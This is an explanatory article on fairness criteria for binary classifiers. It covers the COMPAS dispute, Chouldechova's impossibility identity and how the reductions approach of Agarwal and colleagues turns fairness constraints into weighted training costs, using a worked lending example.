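# The reductions approach to fair classification and why it does not cover predictive parity

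## Fairness criteria for a yes-or-no classifier

A binary classifier is a rule that takes information about a person and returns one of two answers. Banks use such rules to decide which loan applications to approve, and some American courts consult them on how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train these rules to treat groups of people, such as races or sexes, alike. There are several precise definitions of treating groups alike, and a classifier that meets one will often fail another. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gave a general method for training an accurate classifier under a large family of these definitions, using an ordinary learning algorithm as a building block. The family does not include predictive parity, a well-known fairness criterion.

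### One lender, two groups

Each person in the data has a list of features X, a protected attribute A such as race or sex, and a label Y, which is 0 or 1. A classifier h takes X and returns a prediction h(X), also 0 or 1. People with the same value of A form a protected group. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of loans, where X covers a person's demographics, income, payment history and loan amount, A is race, and Y records whether the person defaulted. X may include race itself or a zip code that correlates with it, so predictions can depend on race even when the classifier uses only X.

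Suppose a lender has 600 applications from two groups and (unrealistically) can also see whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Either outcome could be coded as 1. Here Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, so a positive prediction is an approval.

| | Group 1 (200 applicants) | Group 2 (400 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 60 | 60 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 20 | 20 |
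| Rejected, would repay (false negatives) | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected, would default (true negatives) | 80 | 280 |
| **Base rate**: share who would repay | 100/200 = 0.50 | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| **Selection rate**: share approved | 80/200 = 0.40 | 80/400 = 0.20 |
| **True positive rate (TPR)**: share approved among those who would repay | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| **False positive rate (FPR)**: share approved among those who would default | 20/100 = 0.20 | 20/300 ≈ 0.067 |
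| **Precision**: share who would repay among those approved | 60/80 = 0.75 | 60/80 = 0.75 |

Precision is also called positive predictive value, or PPV. It is easy to confuse with the true positive rate because both have the 60 true positives in the numerator. The textbook chapter *Classification* distinguishes them by what each takes as given. The true positive rate is the probability of a positive prediction given a positive label, while precision is the probability of a positive label given a positive prediction.

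Demographic parity requires equal selection rates in all groups. This lender fails it, selecting 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines is a related but looser criterion, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender would fail this too, because group 2's rate is 50% of group 1's. Agarwal and colleagues repeat two standard criticisms of demographic parity. A classifier can satisfy it by judging one group carefully and selecting at random from the other, provided the selection rates match. Even a perfect classifier violates it when the groups' base rates differ.

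Equalized odds avoids both problems. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and so do people who would default. The lender meets the first requirement but not the second, because a future defaulter in group 1 is three times as likely to get a loan as one in group 2. In practice, though, a real lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it cannot fill in the bottom half of the table, as Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) point out in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*.

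Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups. In lending, this means approved borrowers repay at the same rate in every group, which the lender can check from its own records. The lender in the table satisfies it exactly, with a repayment rate of 75% in each group.

The same decisions are therefore fair by one criterion, half fair by another and clearly unfair by a third. Something similar happened publicly in 2016.

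### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were charged with a new offence within two years. Here a positive label is a new offence and a positive prediction is a score of 5 or more, so a false positive hurts the person who receives it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS failed equalized odds because both its false positive rate and its false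 negative rate differed between the two groups.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion, objecting that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates of recidivism. It defended the tool by arguing that it satisfied predictive parity. By ProPublica's own counts, the reoffending rates among defendants with higher scores were fairly close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

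Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the Broward data and found that each side was right about its own criterion. COMPAS had roughly equal precision at cut-offs of 4 or higher (when only scores above the cut-off count as high risk), but unequal error rates at every cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its data, which inflated the two-year recidivism rate to 45.1%; a simple correction lowers it to 36.2%. The mistake probably inflated the precision figures too, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova also notes that the records show who was caught, which may differ from who reoffended, and that this difference may vary by group.

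The error rates matter because courts might use the scores in sentencing. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence in a range and everybody else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences equals the length of the range times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve longer sentences, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend, by about 21% of the range.

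### Chouldechova's identity

In general, Northpointe could not have equalized the error rates across groups while keeping precision equal, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

Take a group of n people with base rate p. It contains np people with a positive label, and the classifier gives a positive prediction to a share TPR of them, which makes np·TPR true positives. Of the n(1−p) people with a negative label it gives a positive prediction to a share FPR, which makes n(1−p)·FPR false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is therefore

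$$\frac{FP}{TP}=\frac{(1-p)\cdot FPR}{p\cdot TPR}.$$

Precision determines the same ratio. A share PPV of the positive predictions is true and a share 1−PPV is false, so FP/TP also equals (1−PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot TPR.$$

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any classifier, regardless of how it was trained, as long as the group contains at least one negative label and one correct positive prediction.

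In the lender's table, both groups have precision 0.75 and true positive rate 0.6, so the last two factors are 1/3 and 0.6 for each group. Only the first factor, the odds of a positive label, differs. For the group with p = 0.5, the odds are 1 and the false positive rate is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20. For the group with p = 0.25, the odds are 1/3 and the false positive rate is 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.067.

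The same formula takes the COMPAS gap apart. The false positive rate for Black defendants was about 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The base rates in the data were 51% and 39%, and the ratio of the corresponding odds is 1.63. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants (72% against 52%), which contributes a factor of 1.38. Its slightly higher precision for them pulls the other way, with a factor of 0.85. Multiply the three and the 1.91 comes back. Most of the disparity that ProPublica found thus goes with the difference in base rates, though a good part belongs to the way the tool distributed its hits and misses. (Whether the difference in recorded base rates is itself just is a separate matter, on which the identity has no bearing.)

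### When the conflict disappears

If base rates differ between groups, a classifier cannot in general have equal precision, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across them. One of the two ways to avoid this conflict is for the base rates to be equal. *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) observes that any combination of the usual criteria is then possible, because the groups can have identical confusion tables.

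The other is usually put as perfect prediction, as in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Strictly, the identity asks for less. If precision is 1 in every group, the middle factor is zero and so is every false positive rate, whatever the base rates. The classifier may still miss plenty of positives, so long as it misses the same share in each group. That hardly helps in practice, since a lender whose approved borrowers never default is not a lender anyone has met. (A classifier whose positive predictions are all wrong slips past the identity too, but nobody wants one.)

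Any two of the three rates can be equal across groups if the third is allowed to differ, and Chouldechova lists the three ways to do this. The lender already uses one of them, with equal precision and true positive rates but different false positive rates.

Suppose the lender instead requires equal precision and equal false positive rates. At precision 0.75, the identity makes the true positive rate three times the false positive rate in group 1 and nine times in group 2. No rate can exceed 1, so the common false positive rate can be at most 1/9, and the true positive rate in group 1 at most 1/3. The lender would have to turn away at least two thirds of the good borrowers in group 1, up from two fifths. The trade-off is similarly bad on the COMPAS data. Chouldechova calculates that if precision and the false positive rate for Black defendants both matched those for white defendants, the classifier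 would miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

The remaining option is to give up predictive parity. Suppose the lender approves 60 future defaulters in group 2, up from 20, so that both groups have a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Precision in group 2 then drops to 60/120 = 0.50. The effect would be milder for COMPAS. If the tool had the same error rates for Black defendants as it has for white defendants, its precision, calculated from the identity, would be about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity may be preferable in at least some cases, and suggests separate cut-offs for the two groups as one way to do this.

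### Demographic parity, and where the results stand now

Demographic parity can also conflict with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the lender that has just equalized its odds, this difference is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and it now approves 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. The difference vanishes only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR, and in the second case the prediction carries no information about the label. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach this conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and give a mortgage example with base rates of 0.33 and 0.10. Both criteria hold in that example because the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those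 who would not, in both groups.

Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold at once. If the original lender approves only 40 people in group 1, of whom 30 repay, then both groups have a selection rate of 0.20 and a precision of 0.75. But good borrowers in group 1 are then half as likely to be approved as those in group 2, with a true positive rate of 0.3 against 0.6.

The last example is consistent with the most general recent statement of the impossibility results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three properties: the same distribution of scores in every group, the same distribution given the true label, and the same meaning for each score. The third property is stronger than predictive parity. For a yes-or-no prediction, it also requires rejected applicants to have the same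 repayment rate in every group, and in the example 44% of those rejected in group 1 would have repaid, against 12.5% in group 2. Defrance and De Bie analyze yes-or-no predictions in more detail. Among seven common criteria, they find 12 combinations, each of at most three criteria, to which no other can be added without making the whole set infeasible or nearly trivial.

The theorems above require exact equality, and they are less restrictive when small gaps are allowed. Smola and Smola derive a bound that relates demographic parity to equalized odds. Their measure of how informative the decision is, TPR − FPR, can be no larger in either group than the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, all divided by the gap in base rates. The equalized lender exactly reaches this limit, which is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. When base rates differ only slightly, a classifier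 can therefore come close to meeting both criteria and still be informative.

Base rates may also change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study settings such as tax compliance, where people choose their label with the classifier in mind. An authority can then equalize the error rates first and adjust the rewards or penalties afterwards until both groups comply at the same rate, at which point predictive parity also holds. However, the same decision may have to carry different consequences for members of different groups. This approach also does not work where the label is already settled, as with a medical diagnosis.

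In other cases, somebody has to choose a criterion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice on how a mistake affects the person concerned. For a screening test that only triggers a second look, the errors to equalize across groups may be the missed cases. For a detention decision, they are the false positives, meaning people jailed who would not have offended.

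## Fairness written as linear constraints

Once somebody has chosen a criterion, the rest is a search: among the classifiers that meet it, find the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues write the search as a single optimization problem:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \mathrm{err}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M\mu(h)\le c.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is a family of classifiers, such as linear rules, decision trees or neural networks, and err(h) is the share of people for whom the prediction h(X) differs from the label Y. Fairness enters only through the inequality, so the user changes only M, μ and c to switch criteria.

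### Moments, matrix and slack

The vector μ(h) is a list of averages called conditional moments. Each has the form

$$\mu_j(h)=\mathbb E\big[g_j(X,A,Y,h(X))\mid \mathcal E_j\big].$$

The event $\mathcal E_j$ determines which people to average over, and the function $g_j$ gives each of them a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case that number is the prediction itself, so the average, or moment, is the share of positive predictions. If the event is "belongs to group 1", the moment is group 1's selection rate, which was 0.40 for the lender with 600 applicants. If the event is "belongs to group 1 and would repay", the moment is group 1's true positive rate, which was 0.60.

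Each row of the matrix M contains the fixed weights for one constraint. The weighted sum of the moments must be no greater than the matching entry of c.

The one condition is that the event $\mathcal E_j$ may not depend on the classifier, although the function $g_j$ may. This keeps the denominator of every average fixed. Group 1 has 200 applicants whichever classifier the lender uses, so each extra approval raises the group's selection rate by 1/200. Precision breaks the condition because it is an average over approved applicants, and different classifiers approve different people. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) lists demographic parity and equalized odds as linear but predictive parity as linear-fractional, since precision is a ratio of two linear quantities.

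### The rows for demographic parity

With two groups, demographic parity needs three moments: the selection rates μ₁ and μ₂ of the groups and the overall selection rate μ⋆. Both groups' rates must equal the overall rate. Since the method works with inequalities, each equality becomes a pair, one limiting how far the group's rate may rise above the overall rate and one limiting how far it may fall below. For the lender, who approves 160 of 600 applicants overall, the four rows give

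$$M\mu(h)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\-1&0&1\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.400\\0.200\\0.267\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.133\\-0.133\\-0.067\\0.067\end{pmatrix}.$$

If c is zero, the lender violates the first row because group 1's rate is above the overall rate, and the fourth because group 2's rate is below it.

Positive entries in c allow small violations. *Reductions*, the guide to this method in the open-source library Fairlearn, warns that the slack limits the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups can differ from each other by up to twice the slack. The factor is exactly two when the groups are the same size. The lender's group 2 is twice as large as group 1, so the overall rate is closer to group 2's rate. This makes the factor 1.5, and a slack of 0.05 therefore permits selection rates 0.075 apart. The entries of c can also differ from one another.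 *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019), which extends the approach from yes-or-no answers to numerical predictions, sets a separate slack for each group.

Part of the slack allows for sampling error. The rates in the training data only estimate those in the population, so a classifier that is fair in the population will usually look slightly unfair in a sample. Agarwal and colleagues therefore increase each entry of c before they train.

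### What changes for equalized odds

Equalized odds compares the same predictions within narrower events, which now include the true label. There are six moments: a true positive rate for each group and one overall, then a false positive rate for each group and one overall. If D is the four-row matrix above, the new matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}D&0\\0&D\end{pmatrix},$$

with eight rows and six columns. The upper block compares true positive rates. All three are 0.60 for the lender, so its four rows give zero. The lower block compares false positive rates, which are 0.200 in group 1, 0.067 in group 2 and 0.100 overall, and its rows come to 0.100, −0.100, −0.033 and 0.033. The lender again violates two rows, both of them about future defaulters.

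Other criteria need only small changes to the constraints. Dropping the lower block leaves only equality of true positive rates, known as equal opportunity. Setting $g_j$ to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and averaging over each whole group, gives equality of error rates. (The lender fails this too, since 30% of its decisions are wrong in group 1 and 15% in group 2.) The events can also include another characteristic, so that a lender compares selection rates only among applicants with similar incomes. Fairlearn supports this but advises caution, because historical bias may also have affected incomes.

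A user can impose several criteria at once by stacking their rows. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) stacks them this way, extends the method to more than two possible predictions, and keeps the rule that no event may depend on the model. But stacking does not avoid the impossibility results. Agarwal and colleagues note that their guarantees become vacuous when the criteria contradict each other.

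### Why the method mixes classifiers

Sometimes no useful single classifier can satisfy the constraints exactly. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which two people from one group and three from the other have positive labels. A classifier can then have a true positive rate of 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The two rates match only if the classifier accepts all five people or none.

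A randomized classifier can do better. It is a probability distribution Q over the classifiers in $\mathcal H$, and it makes each prediction using a classifier h drawn with probability Q(h). In the example, one classifier might accept one person of the two and one of the three, while another accepts one of the two and two of the three. Using each with probability 1/2 gives both groups a true positive rate of 1/2.

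The arithmetic works because error and moments simply average:

$$\mathrm{err}(Q)=\sum_{h}Q(h)\,\mathrm{err}(h),\qquad \mu_j(Q)=\sum_{h}Q(h)\,\mu_j(h).$$

The second equation relies on the condition on events. The people in $\mathcal E_j$ are the same whichever classifier is drawn, so the expected average over them is the weighted average of the individual classifiers' averages.

Suppose the lender has only four rules to choose from: its original rule, the stricter variant that approves 40 people in group 1, and two new rules.

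| Rule | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Selection rate of group 1 minus group 2 | Wrong decisions out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 80 of 200 (0.40) | 80 of 400 (0.20) | +0.20 | 120 |
| h₂ | 40 of 200 (0.20) | 80 of 400 (0.20) | 0 | 140 |
| h₃ | 100 of 200 (0.50) | 200 of 400 (0.50) | 0 | 180 |
| h₄ | 40 of 200 (0.20) | 120 of 400 (0.30) | −0.10 | 140 |

Both h₂ and h₃ satisfy demographic parity. If the lender tosses a fair coin between them for each applicant, it approves an average of 70 people in group 1 and 140 in group 2, a selection rate of 0.35 in each. Any other weights would also keep the two rates equal, because each group's rate is the same weighted average of 0.20 and 0.50. The expected number of wrong decisions is 160, halfway between 140 and 180.

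That mixture is fair but not very accurate. A better one combines two rules that are unfair in opposite directions. Using h₁ a third of the time and h₄ two thirds of the time gives both groups a selection rate of 0.267, with 133 wrong decisions on average. The best single rule that satisfies demographic parity, h₂, makes 140.

Finding the best mixture is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to minimize and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the four probabilities q₁ to q₄. With exact demographic parity, the lender's program is

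$$\min_q\ \frac{120q_1+140q_2+180q_3+140q_4}{600}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.20\,q_1-0.10\,q_4=0,$$

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Its solution is the mixture of h₁ and h₄. If the lender tolerates a difference of 0.05 between the groups, the best mixture uses h₁ and h₄ equally and makes 130 wrong decisions.

In general the program is

$$\min_{Q}\ \mathrm{err}(Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M\mu(Q)\le c,$$

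and a real family of classifiers makes it enormous. There can be one unknown for every distinct way of labelling the training data, which for 600 applicants means up to 2⁶⁰⁰ of them. The solution can still be simple. For two groups, some optimal mixture uses at most two classifiers under demographic parity and at most three under equalized odds, because a linear program needs no more non-zero unknowns than it has independent constraints at their limits (counting the one that makes the probabilities add up to 1). The difficulty is finding those few classifiers without listing all the others.

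Randomization has a price for the people on the receiving end. An applicant whom h₁ would approve and h₄ would reject now has a one-in-three chance of a loan, and another applicant with the same features may get the opposite answer. In the software, Fairlearn can draw a different classifier for each person, and running the same data through it twice may change the predictions. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* defends this on the ground that many definitions of fairness cannot hold without randomization. A mixture also gives up calibrated scores, which matters to anyone who wants to rank applicants. When *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested such mixtures on income data from Alabama, their AUC dropped sharply. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.)

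### Earlier methods

Researchers already had several ways to train fair classifiers in 2018. Pre-processing methods adjust the data and then train a classifier as usual. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) proposed, among other things, changing the labels of some examples or weighting the examples to remove the association between group and label. A third of all the lender's applicants would repay, so if repayment had nothing to do with group, group 1 would contain about 67 good borrowers, not 100. Each of them therefore gets a weight of two thirds in training, while each good borrower in group 2 gets a weight of four thirds. A classifier trained on balanced data can still select the groups at different rates, and Agarwal and colleagues report that pre-processing often left substantial disparities. Kamiran and Calders also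 dealt only with demographic parity and a protected attribute with two values.

Post-processing corrects a classifier's predictions after training. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) bases the final decision only on the trained classifier's output and the person's group. With a yes-or-no output and two groups, the method needs four probabilities of a positive decision, one for each combination of output and group, and a small linear program finds the best ones. The method can enforce equalized odds exactly if each group's true and false positive rates are known. But it needs the protected attribute for every new applicant, and it cannot recover information the classifier discarded.

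Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which post-processing a classifier to equalize the odds makes it much less accurate than it needs to be. Suppose the protected attribute matches the label 95% of the time and the only other feature matches it 90% of the time, with independent errors. The most accurate classifier outputs the protected attribute. Post-processing has no other information to use, so it can equalize the odds only by ignoring that output, which makes it wrong half the time. A classifier that used the other feature would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 10% of the time. The example depends on starting from a yes-or-no prediction. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing is optimal if it starts from the exact probability of a positive label given all the features, but nobody can learn that probability exactly from a finite sample, and a restricted family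 of classifiers may not contain it.

Model-specific methods build fairness into the training of one type of classifier. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) does this for logistic regression and support vector machines, which draw a boundary and predict from the side a person falls on. Selection rates are hard to constrain directly because they are not a convex function of the boundary's parameters, so an optimizer can get stuck at a poor solution. The paper instead limits the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's signed distance from the boundary. This makes training tractable, but zero covariance only means that the groups have the same average distance. If the distances are 3, −1, −1 and −1 in one group and −3, 1, 1 and 1 in the other, both averages are zero, but the classifier selects a quarter of the first group and three quarters of the second.

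Agarwal and colleagues constrain the actual rates during training and treat the learning algorithm as a black box, so their algorithm can search for the most accurate fair mixture of classifiers from whatever family the learner handles. Woodworth and colleagues proved that learning a classifier under equalized odds is computationally hard, and they too turned to a weaker, tractable condition. The reduction leaves this difficulty to the learner, which is assumed to solve weighted classification problems without any fairness constraint. In practice, learners solve those problems only approximately.

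The approach needs the protected attribute in training, because computing a group's selection rate requires knowing who is in the group. Every classifier in the mixture takes only X, so the attribute isn't needed at prediction time unless X includes it, as in the paper's own experiments. Leaving the attribute out of prediction is an advantage where the law forbids a lender to base decisions on race or sex, which American law calls disparate treatment. The approach doesn't help an organisation that never collected the attribute, a case Agarwal and colleagues left open. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) later partly addressed that case with a method that works from a privatized version of the attribute, though its final correction also uses that version at prediction time.

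## Turning the constraints into costs on training examples

The reduction converts every fairness constraint into costs on individual training examples. The learning algorithm it calls therefore only has to handle mistakes that differ in cost, and needs no special handling of groups or fairness.

### Cost-sensitive classification

Ordinary training treats all mistakes alike, which works badly when one label is rare. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, trained a support vector machine on the records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. With equal costs, the classifier missed all the delinquent borrowers. When the cost of missing one was set to four times that of a false alarm, it missed 64% of them.

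Cost-sensitive classification goes further and gives each training example its own pair of costs. Predicting 0 for person i costs $C_i^0$, and predicting 1 costs $C_i^1$. A cost-sensitive learner returns the classifier with the smallest total:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\Big[h(X_i)\,C_i^1+\big(1-h(X_i)\big)\,C_i^0\Big].$$

Most software accepts a label and a weight for each example, and the two costs can be converted into that form. Suppose predicting 0 for someone costs 5 and predicting 1 costs 2. Every classifier incurs a cost of at least 2 for this person, and one that predicts 0 incurs 3 more. The example therefore has the same effect as one with label 1 and weight 3. In general, the weight is $|C_i^0-C_i^1|$, and the label is 1 if $C_i^0\ge C_i^1$ and 0 otherwise. The total cost then equals the weighted number of mistakes plus the sum of each person's smaller cost, and that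 sum is the same for every classifier.

### From the Lagrangian to a list of costs

Agarwal and colleagues replace the hard limits $M\mu(h)\le c$ with prices. Each constraint k gets a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k\ge 0$, the price per unit of violation, and the sum of the error and the charges is the Lagrangian:

$$L(h,\lambda)=\mathrm{err}(h)+\sum_k\lambda_k\Big(\sum_j M_{kj}\,\mu_j(h)-c_k\Big).$$

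The algorithm adjusts the multipliers between rounds but holds them fixed within each round. With the multipliers fixed, the Lagrangian splits into one term per person.

The error is already in that form. Writing $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it does not,

$$\mathrm{err}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\{h(X_i)\neq Y_i\}.$$

If the people in the event $\mathcal E_j$ make up a share $p_j$ of the training data, there are $np_j$ of them. Dividing by $p_j$ turns their average into a sum over everybody, in which people outside the event contribute zero:

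$$\mu_j(h)=\frac{1}{np_j}\sum_{i\in\mathcal E_j}g_j\big(i,h(X_i)\big)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf 1\{i\in\mathcal E_j\}}{p_j}\,g_j\big(i,h(X_i)\big).$$

Here $g_j(i,\hat y)$ is short for $g_j(X_i,A_i,Y_i,\hat y)$. Substituting both expressions gives

$$L(h,\lambda)=-\sum_k\lambda_kc_k+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathbf 1\{h(X_i)\neq Y_i\}+\sum_{k,j}\frac{M_{kj}\lambda_k}{p_j}\,\mathbf 1\{i\in\mathcal E_j\}\,g_j\big(i,h(X_i)\big)\Big].$$

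The first term does not involve the classifier. The bracket for person i involves it only through the prediction $h(X_i)$, which is 0 or 1, so the bracket has two possible values. Those are the two costs:

$$C_i^{\hat y}=\mathbf 1\{Y_i\neq\hat y\}+\sum_{k,j}\frac{M_{kj}\lambda_k}{p_j}\,\mathbf 1\{i\in\mathcal E_j\}\,g_j(i,\hat y),\qquad \hat y\in\{0,1\}.$$

Minimizing the Lagrangian over classifiers is now a cost-sensitive classification problem. The Lagrangian of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' Lagrangians, so it can't be lower than that of its best member. The learner therefore needs to return only one classifier at this stage.

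Each constraint is divided by $p_j$, which can be computed from the data before training starts. For the lender with 600 applicants, it is 1/3 for group 1 and 2/3 for group 2. With equal multipliers, an approval in group 1 therefore carries twice the cost of one in group 2, because it changes its group's selection rate by twice as much. For precision, $p_j$ changes with the classifier, so the costs can't be written down in advance.

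### Demographic parity, worked through

For demographic parity, $g_j$ is the prediction itself, so predicting 0 incurs no fairness charge. Predicting 1 incurs a charge that depends only on the person's group:

$$C_i^0=\mathbf 1\{Y_i\neq0\},\qquad C_i^1=\mathbf 1\{Y_i\neq1\}+\delta_{A_i},\qquad \delta_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}-\sum_{a'}\lambda_{a'}.$$

Group a has two constraints, one limiting how far its selection rate can exceed the overall rate and one limiting how far it can fall short. The number $\lambda_a$ is the first constraint's multiplier minus the second's, so it can be negative. The final sum comes from the overall selection rate, which has $p_j=1$ because it covers everyone.

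Take a data set in which group a makes up 25% of the people and group b 75%. Let $\lambda_a=-0.1$ and $\lambda_b=0$, as might happen when the classifier has been selecting too few people from group a. Then

$$\delta_a=\frac{-0.1}{0.25}+0.1=-0.3,\qquad \delta_b=\frac{0}{0.75}+0.1=0.1.$$

Predicting 1 costs 0.3 less than before in group a and 0.1 more in group b. The learner receives four kinds of example:

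| Group | True label | Cost of predicting 0 | Cost of predicting 1 | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| a | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The labels stay the same and only the weights change. In group a, a missed positive now has nearly twice the weight of a false positive. For people in that group whose chance of a positive label is 0.4, predicting 1 gives an expected weighted error of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and predicting 0 gives 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, so the better prediction is 1. With equal weights, the better prediction would be 0. The break-even probability falls from 0.5 to 0.35 in group a and rises to 0.55 in group b. In general it is $(1+\delta_a)/2$.

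If a classifier does not take group membership as an input, its break-even probability for each combination of features depends on the average charge for people with those features. If half of them belong to group a, the average charge is −0.1 and the break-even probability is 0.45. If a quarter do, the same share as in the whole data set, the charges cancel and the break-even probability stays at 0.5.

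The charges always cancel in this way, $\sum_a p_a\delta_a=0$, because a classifier that selects everybody satisfies demographic parity, so its net charge must be zero. With two groups, one number therefore fixes both charges. Agarwal and colleagues use this in a simpler version of their method, which tries a grid of values for that number.

The lender's four rules show how the learner's choice depends on δ. Group 2 is twice as large as group 1, so adding δ to the total cost for each approval in group 1 means subtracting δ/2 for each approval in group 2. Rule h₁ makes 120 wrong decisions and approves 80 people in each group, for a total cost of 120 + 80δ − 40δ = 120 + 40δ. Rule h₄ makes 140 wrong decisions and approves 40 people in group 1 and 120 in group 2, for a total of 140 + 40δ − 60δ = 140 − 20δ. The two fair rules, h₂ and h₃, have totals of 140 and 180 for every δ. The rule with the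 lowest total is h₁ when δ is below 1/3 and h₄ when it is above. At δ = 1/3 the two tie at 133.3, which is also the expected number of wrong decisions for the best fair mixture. No value of δ gives h₂ the lowest total, even though it is the best single rule that satisfies demographic parity.

### When a label flips

Larger charges can change the training labels as well as the weights. With $\lambda_a=-0.4$ in the example with group shares of 25% and 75%, $\delta_a$ is −1.2 and $\delta_b$ is 0.4. For a person in group a whose true label is 0, predicting 0 has a cost of 0 and predicting 1 has a cost of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Predicting 1 has the lower cost, so the training label becomes 1, with weight 0.2. Everyone in group a then has the training label 1. A charge above +1 instead turns positive labels into negative ones.

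The threshold is 1 because an ordinary mistake has a cost of 1. Once the fairness cost outweighs that, the learner lowers its total cost by misclassifying the person. For small groups, a small multiplier is enough to do this. If only one group has a non-zero multiplier, its fairness cost is $\lambda_a(1/p_a-1)$, so for a group that makes up 1% of the data, any multiplier above about 0.01 in absolute value flips labels.

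### Charges under other criteria

Equalized odds has a separate charge for each combination of group and true label:

$$\delta_{(a,y)}=\frac{\lambda_{(a,y)}}{p_{(a,y)}}-\sum_{a'}\frac{\lambda_{(a',y)}}{p_{(\star,y)}},$$

where $p_{(a,y)}$ is the share of people in group a with label y and $p_{(\star,y)}$ is the share of all people with label y. The original lender breaks only the constraints on false positive rates, so a first correction can leave the good borrowers alone. Future defaulters in group 1 are a sixth of all applicants and those in group 2 are half, so a charge of 0.3 in group 1 goes with a discount of 0.1 in group 2. The defaulters' weights become 1.3 and 0.9, and every good borrower keeps a weight of 1.

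Kamiran and Calders' older reweighting method gives good borrowers in the lender's group 2 a weight of 4/3 and future defaulters a weight of 8/9. The reduction cannot produce that pair under demographic parity, because the two weights in a group are then 1 − δ and 1 + δ, which add up to 2 until labels start to flip, while 4/3 and 8/9 add up to 20/9. The reduction can produce all four of the older method's weights under equalized odds, as Agarwal and colleagues note, even though Kamiran and Calders designed their method for demographic parity.

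If the criterion is equal error rates, the cost applies to both false positives and false negatives. Every example in a group then has the same weight, and the group with the higher error rate gets more weight in training.

### What the learner has to supply

The reduction's main practical advantage is that the training code can stay the same. Fairlearn requires only that a base learner have a fit method that accepts example weights and a predict method. The library relabels and reweights the examples outside the learner. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments with standard implementations of logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, and switching between the two requires no new fairness code.

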